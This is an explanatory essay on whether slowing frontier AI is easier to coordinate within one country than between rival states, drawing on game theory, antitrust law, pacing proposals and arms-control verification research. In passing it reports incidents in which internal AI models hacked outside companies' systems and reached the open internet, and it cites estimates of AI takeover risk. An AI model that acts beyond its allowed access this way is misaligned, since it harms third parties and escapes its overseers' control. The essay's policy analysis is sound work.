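# Is AI governance easier to coordinate within a country than between countries?

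## What does it mean to call domestic coordination easier?

AI governance consists of the laws, agreements, standards and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the current debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which only a few companies build. Many researchers, and by September 2026 the heads of several of these companies, want that work to slow down. They fear that developers will lose control of systems they do not fully understand, and that people will use such systems for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But a developer that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. Slowing down therefore calls for coordination, and many supporters of a slowdown expect companies within one country to coordinate more easily than rival states can.

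The tenth essay in Joe Carlsmith's series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, published in March 2026, discusses capability restraint, which means slowing, limiting or stopping the development of more capable AI for the sake of safety. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, is "comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation" but still fairly pessimistic about it in absolute terms. He considers collective restraint between countries the hardest case. National governments already exist to solve coordination problems that private actors leave unsolved, whereas no body has equivalent power over states, and he doubts that anyone should want one. He claims only that restraint is easier within a country than between countries, so someone could agree with him while giving a strict national rule one chance in five and a treaty one in fifty,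 and thus expecting both to fail.

### Who has to agree

Carlsmith separates individual restraint, which a single actor can exercise alone, from collective restraint, in which several actors slow down through interaction with each other or with an outside body such as a regulator. A company that is ahead can "burn a lead", using its advantage to do safety work without falling behind. It can also drop out of the race and accept falling behind. But the first option lasts only as long as the lead, and under the second, the remaining companies continue to create the risk that the company left to avoid. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried a limited form of individual restraint in 2026. Neither instituted a formal pause, but according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, they paused training on new models after incidents in which internal models had hacked outside sites, and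 largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards.

Companies can also slow down together without a law. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, would have developers halt together when one of them discovers a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The essay *an easy coordination problem* points out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all warn of the danger while taking part in the race, and asks what would stop them from meeting and agreeing to pause. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles.

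A national rule goes further than a voluntary pact because it binds companies that would rather stay out. Agreements among allied states go further still, and agreements that include rivals go furthest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) arranged his proposals roughly along this scale. Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-like access whatever its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Amodei mainly distinguishes between democracies and autocracies rather than between individual countries, and Carlsmith likewise thinks his own comparative optimism plausibly extends to close allies. An agreement between the United States and Britain would legally be international,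 but most of the worries about rivals would not apply.

The main actors on the American side are the companies those four men lead, the White House and Congress, and states such as California and New York, which have passed their own laws for frontier developers. The White House wants to keep the American lead over China. On the Chinese side are the state and companies such as Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields) with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) notes that state interference with private firms is more common in China and that firms there represent the state's interests. If this is right, domestic coordination is a different task in Beijing than in Washington. China's commerce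 ministry has also dismissed Amodei's essay as a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

### What they would be agreeing to

In *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Koonin (2026) distinguishes regulating how people use AI from regulating how companies develop more capable AI. He finds that regulating use, which covers hiring, lending, medical diagnosis, policing and driverless cars, is feasible and already under way. Development means the research and large training runs that produce the next generation of models, and he concludes that no country acting alone can constrain what capabilities exist.

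Koonin's first reason for that conclusion is that an AI agreement would be hard to verify, because inspectors can detect a uranium enrichment plant but not a training run. He also expects states to keep agreements that require little sacrifice and to defect from those that require a lot, and giving up AI capability would reduce their military and economic power. Finally, he argues that AI's benefits in medicine, farming and education reach so many people that no government could sustain restraint for long. He still considers domestic oversight of AI development worthwhile because it makes a country's companies more transparent and accountable, but he objects to presenting it as control over development worldwide.

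Koonin complains that people treat "regulate AI" as a single project, so rules on developing AI seem more credible because rules on using it are feasible. But a long list of national laws on hiring software, for example, is very weak evidence that a government could hold back a training run.

His argument about verification is less convincing for frontier AI than for AI in general. The undetectable project he describes trains a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on rented machines, and that model is much smaller than the leading systems. Carlsmith starts instead from frontier work, which depends on very large amounts of compute (chips, data centres and electricity). The chips come from a very specific supply chain, which gives anyone who wants to restrain development a place to intervene.

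Rules on development also vary in how much they demand. A pause is a temporary halt to development above a stated level of capability or computing power. Pacing means controlling how fast more capable AI arrives, without necessarily halting development. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, counts a pause as the simplest form of pacing and suggests imposing one by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. Inference means running existing models, so this would leave no compute for training new ones. A milder rule might reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research. Amodei uses "pacing" more narrowly and says it does not mean halting training or technical progress.

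*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), gives these terms a mathematical form. Each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. Racing is speed 1 and pausing is speed 0. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety, and the further ahead it is, the higher the risk can be. Firms whose capability is level with safety can pace by moving at speed g, which keeps the risk at zero while progress continues.

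### What "easier" could mean

People who call domestic coordination easier may mean that a government is more likely to adopt it, that it takes less time to set up, that the rules can be stricter, or that they will last longer. They may also mean that a given effort does more to lower the risk to the world when it is made at home. Domestic coordination can be easier in one of these senses without being easier in the others.

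The AI Futures Project compares domestic with international pacing on several of these counts. The US government can impose many pacing measures alone, though some may need Congress, while an international agreement needs the consent of at least one more government. Getting that consent takes longer. The US government could appoint outside auditors by itself, for example, but under an agreement with China the two governments would have to agree on who the auditors are. Domestic pacing therefore does better on adoption and speed, but international pacing does better on durability and effect. The group expects domestic rules to have a fairly short life, and estimates that pacing in the United States alone would gain at most a year or so before China caught up, compared with years and potentially decades for an international agreement. These estimates are judgments, and the group worked out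 its proposals in about a week. Still, the pattern does not depend on the exact figures, because a national rule leaves foreign developers free to continue.

Even domestic coordination can be slow relative to AI development. Amodei says passing laws can take time while AI advances very quickly, so he wants companies to set voluntary standards in parallel (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

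A policy that is more likely to be adopted can still have a smaller expected benefit. Suppose a national law requiring companies to publish their safety tests has an 80% chance of passing and would lower the worldwide probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, while a treaty limiting development has a 5% chance and would lower it by 5 points. The law is sixteen times as likely to be adopted, but its expected benefit is 0.08 points (0.8 × 0.1), compared with 0.25 for the treaty (0.05 × 5). If the treaty's chances fall to 1%, its expected benefit drops to 0.05 points, and the law's is higher. These numbers are invented, but anyone who argues that the easier policy should come first is relying on some estimates of this kind. Carlsmith treats likelihood and effect separately. He thinks it decently likely that governments will pass domestic rules with real force, some of them aimed at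 loss of control, but he leaves open whether those rules would be enough.

Comparing domestic with international coordination is also misleading if the rules differ in strictness. In an essay reported on by the Los Angeles Times, Amodei ranks possible international agreements by how feasible they are. He considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, the most feasible. He thinks it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a "speed limit" for AI systems that build improved versions of themselves. Comparing a mild reporting law in one country with a worldwide speed limit would therefore show only that mild rules are easier to agree on than strict ones.

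### Two kinds of race

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, offers two standard explanations for why developers who all fear a disaster would need help to avoid it. Both involve two players, A and B, which may be companies or countries. Each player either slows down or races. In the tables below, 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 is its worst.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by racing whatever the other does:

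| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| A races | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by slowing down. One scenario in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of such games for testing AI systems, applies this to autonomous weapons. Two states would both prefer a verifiable limit to an arms race, but each would most like to build while the other holds back, and most fears holding back while the other builds.

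A stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. It differs in one respect, which is that a player no longer wants to race if the other slows down:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A: 4, B: 4 | A: 1, B: 3 |
| A races | A: 3, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

This game has two stable outcomes, one where both players slow down and one where both race. In each, neither player gains by changing course alone. The players need confidence in each other more than they need punishment, because a player who trusts the other to slow down has no reason to cheat.

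The literature does not show that companies play a stag hunt while states play a prisoner's dilemma. Axios described companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), while *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives rival nations the payoffs of a stag hunt. Carlsmith argues that a race between two countries can also be a stag hunt, because winning is worth little if it greatly raises the chance of extinction. He adds a case that fits neither game, in which a government that does not believe in the danger will race whatever its rival does and would not even want both to slow down.

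The game two states are playing depends on their beliefs about the risks and rewards of racing, and on how close they are to each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause. When both see the cost of losing control as high enough, each pauses in its own interest, even if the other does not. When they see it as low relative to the advantage of winning, both race, especially if they are nearly level. Between these cases, the game is a stag hunt, which the paper calls a world of trust. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, so it is useful mainly for showing what the outcome depends on.

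Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result for firms. In their model, with no government to enforce anything, only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low. At intermediate risk both racing and pacing are stable, and at high risk racing is no longer stable. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Part of the difference between the domestic and international cases may then be how easily competitors' actions can be observed. When firms can hide new capabilities for a time, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The AI Futures Project expects auditors working inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, to be enough for domestic rules. For an agreement between states it wants hardware-based checks, such as taps on data-centre networks, because a government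 can evade inspection in ways a company can't.

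## How does a government make coordination among companies easier?

A national rule binds even companies that would rather stay out, because most of their offices, staff, bank accounts and data centres are within reach of the country's courts. A government can therefore make all companies take part, send in inspectors, punish those that break the rules, compensate those that lose the most, and settle disputes, all of which are hard for companies to do among themselves.

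Other industries offer precedents for inspection. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis of Amodei's proposal by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that he compared his embedded evaluators to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks, with broad access to data and staff. Carlsmith points to nuclear power and commercial flight, where companies must make a detailed case that their systems are safe. He thinks a company that risks killing everyone should have to do at least as much, and that it should be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the company meets clear standards.

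A government can also limit what companies lose when they stop dangerous work. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that officials plan in advance how to move researchers and compute away from such work while keeping AI companies commercially viable. To settle disputes, a law can let a regulator decide whether a model is dangerous enough to trigger a pause and when the pause ends. Companies in a private pact would have to agree on who makes each decision.

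The argument depends on a government having most of these powers at once. A government that can punish companies but cannot inspect them is not much better at coordinating them than they are themselves.

### When does a company comply?

Suppose a company cares only about money. It will comply with a rule when

p × F > G

where p is the probability that the government detects a breach, F is the penalty, and G is what the company would gain by breaking the rule. If a breach would earn 2 billion dollars and inspectors would detect it half the time, the penalty has to exceed 4 billion. If they would detect it 80% of the time, 2.5 billion is enough. Heavier penalties can therefore make up for weaker inspection. The AI Futures Project relies on this when it suggests that, if the government is willing to punish harshly, interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might be enough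 to check how a company uses its compute.

The condition is hard to meet for frontier AI because the gain may be so large. Suppose a company expects a secret training run to win it the market, which it values at 200 billion dollars. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine has to exceed 400 billion dollars to deter it. Few companies could pay that, and raising a fine past the point where it would bankrupt the company adds no deterrence. *Coordinated Pausing* raises a similar problem with private contracts, since a developer could break its promise to pause and pay the damages. Penalties tied to revenue would make breaking the promise more expensive.

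If the government finds the secret run in time and stops it, the company never gets the model, whereas a company that pays a fine may still have it. But a stop order alone is a weak deterrent, because a company with nothing else to lose might as well try. Requiring a licence to sell any model puts the company's existing business at risk too. If, to use invented figures, that business is worth $500 billion, a 50% chance of losing the licence is an expected loss of $250 billion, more than the $200 billion the company hoped to gain. The choice of penalty can therefore matter as much as its size.

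A government can collect a fine years after an offence, but an order to stop a training run works only if inspectors find the breach before the run ends. No penalty is any use after a catastrophe, so the AI Futures Project wants assessors to estimate a company's risk in advance.

### Why companies struggle without a state

Much of *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, concerns how companies could coordinate a pause without a regulator. If a model failed a safety test, companies would stop training and deploying it and similar models. The failed model's developer would then investigate and add safeguards, and work would resume only when the models met agreed safety thresholds.

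The paper sets out four versions of the pause, which differ mainly in who enforces it. In the first, public pressure does. In the second, developers sign a contract with financial penalties and an independent arbitrator. In the third, each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tests everyone's models and tells the others when one fails. In the fourth, the law requires the pause and a regulator enforces it. The paper considers the shared auditor the best compromise between what is desirable and what is feasible, but it recommends an eventual legal requirement because only a regulator can secure the highest level of compliance. Companies could also abuse the private versions. One that has fallen behind may want to trigger a pause to catch up, and a leader may want one to hold its rivals back. The paper's case rests on plausibility, as there was no practical experience to draw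 on.

Only one case is discussed here, but it shows the weakness of a pledge that a company can rewrite itself. In February 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic can still give up a lead by pausing under the new policy, but it no longer promises to pause when that would mean falling behind.

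*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to explain why such pledges are hard to keep. In the model, three labs each decide what share of their compute to use for making AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period", from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. Slower development gives safety research more time to reduce the danger of each later, more capable system.

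Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. He calls this amount the hurdle, and measures it in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. When a common rule slows every lab equally, the only cost of a month's delay is that the profits arrive a month later. Gan sets that cost at 0.25% a month. A lab that decides alone has a much higher hurdle:

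N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early. The first term is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%, which is higher than 0.25% because each lab ignores the damage its own speed could do to the other two. The second term is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%, and reflects the lab's fear of losing the prize. The two terms add up to about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

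The racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, get through the takeoff period in 18 months, and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule stretches the period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%. Gan chooses the rule that gives the labs the highest combined payoff, and all three do better under it than in the race. But each lab would gain by speeding up again, so he concludes that a voluntary pledge would not hold. If one lab slows to the coordinated pace alone, its rivals only cut their capability research from 50% to 35% of their compute. The risk then falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one under the common rule.

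Fines might have to be so large because a secret lead could be very valuable. By Gan's numbers, a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a one-in-three chance when all three are level. If the prize were worth a trillion dollars, a secret one-year lead would be worth about $220 billion, before allowing for the extra danger.

The calibration is illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research, and adjusted the strength of the competition until the model reproduced that share. The model produces the 69 months, but the figure depends on those inputs and on a rule so strict that labs spend only 0.06% of their compute on capability research. If the rule may delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the period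 lasts 30 months and the risk is 47%. The common rule also helps less if AI is less dangerous to begin with. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the rule removes 21 percentage points instead of 69, and if that risk is below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, which Gan treats in a separate paper. The model is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

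The effect of a rule also depends on what it covers. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% but can still choose its speed, the labs raise capability research to 75%. The risk falls to 53.6%, about a third of the improvement from a common rule on speed. The labs reach the slower pace without a speed limit in only one case, where every lab publishes all its findings immediately and none can get ahead. But a lab that published late or kept some work private would regain an advantage, so this arrangement would also need enforcement.

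### The antitrust problem

Companies that try to bind each other may also break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal whatever the motive, and judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output, in which case a safety justification would probably not make it legal. An agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would look very different to a court, but it is a much weaker form of coordination because it leaves each company free to race. A federal statute on joint research offers only partial protection.

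Lawyers disagree about how much of an obstacle antitrust law is. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies put themselves in a difficult position by talking about a slowdown, when they could have stressed shared safety procedures and let slower releases follow. The article also reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to do better on emissions than the law required. The comparison is imperfect because the AI companies would be agreeing to increase the public's protection rather than limit it.

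A court may now have to decide whether AI companies' leaders made an illegal deal when they publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying subscribers sued the companies over the alleged deal in September 2026, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. The subscribers claim that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. But they do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

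An exemption does not look likely soon. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the administration, according to the title, saw as an attempt to protect their market position. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Companies also lack official guidance. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026.

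Antitrust law is an obstacle to companies in one country agreeing among themselves to limit AI development, but not to governments agreeing to do so by treaty. If a government orders each company to slow down, the companies do not need an agreement with each other, and the antitrust problem largely disappears. The case that coordination is easier within a country is therefore much stronger when the state requires it than when companies arrange it themselves.

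### What the government could require

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four instruments for pacing American companies. It would start with the first, a pause, as a stopgap, then replace the pause with the second or third instrument and work towards the fourth, which it considers the best if the government can run it well.

| Instrument | Example | What auditors would check | Main weakness |
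|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves outside customers | That no compute goes to training | Companies can prepare data for later training, and people can still make models more efficient |
| Compute shares | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Where compute goes and whether results appear | Safety research can also make AI more capable |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least 9 months ago | Which uses of AI count as AI research | Exceptions for safety work could become loopholes |
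| Risk cap | Less than a 1% existential risk per month | Each company's future risk | Depends on judgement, and is open to pressure and abuse |

The rule on compute shares has to deal with companies that label capability research as safety research. Regulators would struggle to tell the two apart, so the AI Futures Project would make companies publish the results and most of the code from their safety research. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The same mechanism slows the labs in Gan's case of full publication. The required share could start at about 5% and rise to 25% once the rule works. Companies would also have to stop training on customer data and stop buying AI-generated data from outside, because customers could otherwise do part of the research for them.

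Under the risk cap, several independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's work in the coming period, and the government would limit the weighted average of their estimates. In the group's example, the cap lowers the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The group admits that 40% is an enormous risk to allow. By comparison, American aviation rules permit at most one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

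### Could it do so today?

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require pacing "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". This is plausible for the simplest measures, as far as checking compliance goes. To enforce a pause, for example, auditors mainly have to establish whether a company is training models at all. IFP, which is more wary of slowing AI down, also thinks the threat of legal action may make domestic enforcement feasible today without new technology.

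The claim is weaker on legal authority. Besides the measures that may need Congress, the AI Futures Project concedes that creating an agency that can compel audits may take a new law. It mentions a possible way to act on the supply of compute through the Defense Production Act, which gives the president some powers over industry for national defence. But it does not argue that this or any other existing statute would let the president order companies to stop training. A company that loses billions under such an order would have good reason to challenge it in court, and penalties would deter little if a judge suspended them. The government may therefore have the practical means to require pacing before it has a clear legal right to do so.

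IFP says the government also lacks the institutions it would need to keep up with technical developments, advise political leaders and coordinate a response. It wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's body for evaluating AI, at least $84 million a year, and an earlier IFP proposal called for 184 staff. IFP expects managing a response to automated AI research to take substantially more.

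Governments also have little information about incidents at AI companies. IFP notes that neither California's nor New York's law on frontier developers would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. When a government has to wait for a company or its victims to report such an incident, the company partly controls the probability of detection. Outside auditors could help. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, already has employee-level access to some of Anthropic's systems, but Anthropic granted this access voluntarily.

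Some of these gaps were already clear in 2023, when Toner and Fist, two policy researchers, summarised a series of workshops on regulating frontier AI and concluded that licences for training were not yet practical. Agencies lacked expertise, methods for managing the risks were immature, and even defining "frontier AI" was difficult. A legal threshold based on compute would be easy to measure, but it would encourage companies to stay just below it, much as people split up bank transfers to avoid the American requirement to report transactions above 10,000 dollars. Toner and Fist recommended starting with a register of large models, so that the government could learn what companies were building and develop its own expertise. Methods of testing models have improved since then, but IFP was still asking for the basic institutions in 2026.

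A government without enough inspectors has to rely on simple rules. A complete pause is the simplest of the four instruments, but it also restricts companies most, so it needs the firmest legal basis and gives them the most reason to resist. The risk cap would let companies continue wherever they could show that their work was safe, but it requires skilled assessors and a government willing to act on their estimates. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends testing the rules and auditing arrangements now, beginning with a requirement to devote 5% to 20% of compute to safety.

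## Why is it hard for rival states to bind each other?

Nobody can inspect or punish the United States or China the way a government can inspect or punish a company. Scholars of international relations call this anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can enforce agreements between them. States still regularly trade, sign treaties and form alliances under anarchy. But Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, points out that states cannot guarantee they will keep their promises, because they cannot hand final control over their conduct to anyone else.

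Kenneth Waltz made anarchy the foundation of his *Theory of International Politics* (1979), a central realist text. According to Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), realists accept that states can cooperate when they only need to coordinate, for example by choosing a telecommunications standard. Realists expect much less cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas, which they think are more common and more fundamental in international politics.

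Anarchy also means that each state must provide for its own defence, and much of what it does to protect itself makes other states less safe. This problem is known as the security dilemma, and Jervis (1978) set out its consequences in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*. If one country builds missiles to deter an attack, its neighbour sees missiles that could hit its cities, and may build more in response. As Glaser (1997) notes in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war this way.

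Jervis argues that states are more likely to cooperate when each loses little if the other cheats, gains little by cheating, gains a lot from mutual cooperation, and expects the other to cooperate. He also argues that the security dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software so that engineers can repair them can also find flaws in a rival's software, and an outsider who knows only that the model exists cannot tell which use the government intends.

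AI also affects Jervis's other conditions, in some ways favoring cooperation and in others discouraging it. If uncontrolled development could kill everyone, both countries gain a great deal by cooperating. But if the winner of the race could dominate the loser permanently, a country that keeps its word while its rival cheats could lose everything.

### Agreeing on the terms

Even if the United States and China both preferred some kind of pause to an unrestricted race, they would still have to agree on which pause. Stopping both countries where they are would preserve the leader's advantage, while letting the other catch up first would erase it. Fearon argues that nearly all international cooperation begins with a disagreement of this kind, which states have to settle before they face the problem of cheating. Earlier theorists had tended to treat each issue as involving one problem or the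 other.

In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals. Both would rather have either deal than none, but each prefers a different one. Each can hold out for the deal it prefers, and both pay a cost for as long as they have no agreement. Once one of them gives in, they start to cooperate, but either can cheat, and the other needs some time to notice. If a state catches its rival cheating, both stop cooperating for good. Cheating does not pay as long as, for each state,

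r × D ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Here r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, D is the time its rival takes to notice a breach and respond, and a is the state's yearly gain while it cheats undetected. Its yearly cost once cooperation has collapsed is c, its yearly benefit from the deal is z, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose z is 0.5, c is 1 and r is 10% for both states. If cheating is worth 2 a year, the deal holds even if the rival takes almost seven years to notice and respond. If cheating is worth 50 a year, the rival has to do so within four months. These numbers are only illustrative, but a secret lead in AI could plausibly be worth far more than the benefits of a treaty. The treaty would then need very fast detection.

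States that care more about the future are easier to hold to an agreement. Earlier theorists concluded that a long future favours cooperation. Fearon's main result is that caring about the future also makes the terms harder to settle. If a deal will last for decades, better terms bring decades of extra benefits, so each state has reason to hold out longer for them.

In one of his examples, the winner of the dispute does about 20% better than the loser, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the model's slowest outcome, the states take an average of one year to agree, with about a 63% chance of agreeing in the first year. If leaders discount the future by only 5% a year, the average wait rises to two years, and the chance of agreement in the first year falls to 39%. An AI treaty could shape the balance of power for a very long time, so both countries would have reason to fight hard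 over its terms.

Uncertainty about who is ahead makes this worse. In Fearon's model, when each state knows how much it loses without a deal but not how much its rival loses, the state that loses less holds out longer, and both hold out partly to show that they can. He finds this kind of reasoning in the early Cold War. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States a bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". An American official who expects the lead over China in AI to grow has the same reason to wait, and so does a Chinese official who expects China to catch up.

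States settle sooner when going without a deal would do them great harm, so leaders who think the race is likely to end in catastrophe should be less willing to hold out for better terms. A credible deadline can also speed agreement. In the trade talks that ended in 1967, governments made the decisive concessions only when the American president's authority to negotiate was about to expire.

The result also depends on how states bargain. Fearon allows only two possible deals, and he concedes that if states can offer compromises, it is theoretically unclear whether a long future causes delay. He tests the idea on a few historical cases, not systematically. The more secure part of his argument is that states can fail to agree even when both want a deal and each could check that the other was keeping it.

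### The cost of letting inspectors in

Closer inspection would make cheating harder to hide, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that many agreements fail because of what inspectors might learn. Inspections strict enough to prove that a state is keeping its word may also reveal secrets that help its rival attack or outbuild it. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman assured Nikita Khrushchev that the United States would not use inspections for spying, Khrushchev replied that a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese will take the cheese (quoted in Fearon).

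In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret while the other tries to find out. They can make a deal in which the first state does not arm and the second gives it something in return. If we leave out discounting, which the model includes, the first state has no reason to cheat in secret when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

where λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two states by sparing them an arms race or a war. G is what the first state would gain by arming successfully, compared with what it would get if its rival caught and punished it, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose that λ is 10%, S is 10, k is 1 and G is 50. The right side is then 4, and τ has to be at least one third. If G rises to 80, τ has to be at least two thirds.

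Sometimes spies and satellites alone can detect cheating well enough. If they can't, the first state has to admit inspectors, which raises τ but also improves the rival's prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of openness, the rival gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If that limit is at τ = 0.5, the two states can agree when G is 50 but not when it is 80.

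Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would leave neither side militarily worse off than without an agreement, and both would save the cost of arming. Fear of cheating therefore can't fully explain why states reject arms control; they must also fear what else inspectors would learn.

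Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is an example. The United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Inspectors had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

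States that nobody was trying to overthrow had the same worry. In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far the country's stocks of war material had run down. In the 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities at any time and place, but American policymakers later decided they could not accept the same inspections at home.

Coe and Vaynman call arms control exceedingly rare, but they support this with spending figures rather than a count of agreements. The world spent about 2.7 trillion dollars on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of its output, and states arm largely without agreed limits. The rivalries in their study (Iraq and the United States, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers) account for almost 40% of military spending over the past two centuries. Fear of inspections explains only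 part of that share, because it blocked only some of the possible agreements in each case. They note that agreements have become more common, especially since the mid-twentieth century, and suspect that satellites and electronic surveillance are the reason.

### What this means for AI

Some technologies are much easier to limit than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and the civilian economy use them. An agreement needs more inspection when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and inspectors are likely to see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

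| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements possible with limited access for inspectors |
| **Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

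By these criteria, AI falls in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", because the same model can help a hospital and an army, and both use AI for many purposes. Their comparison suggests that a treaty banning only military AI would be very hard to verify. It does not prove that an AI agreement is impossible, since it rests on qualitative case studies and sets aside political factors.

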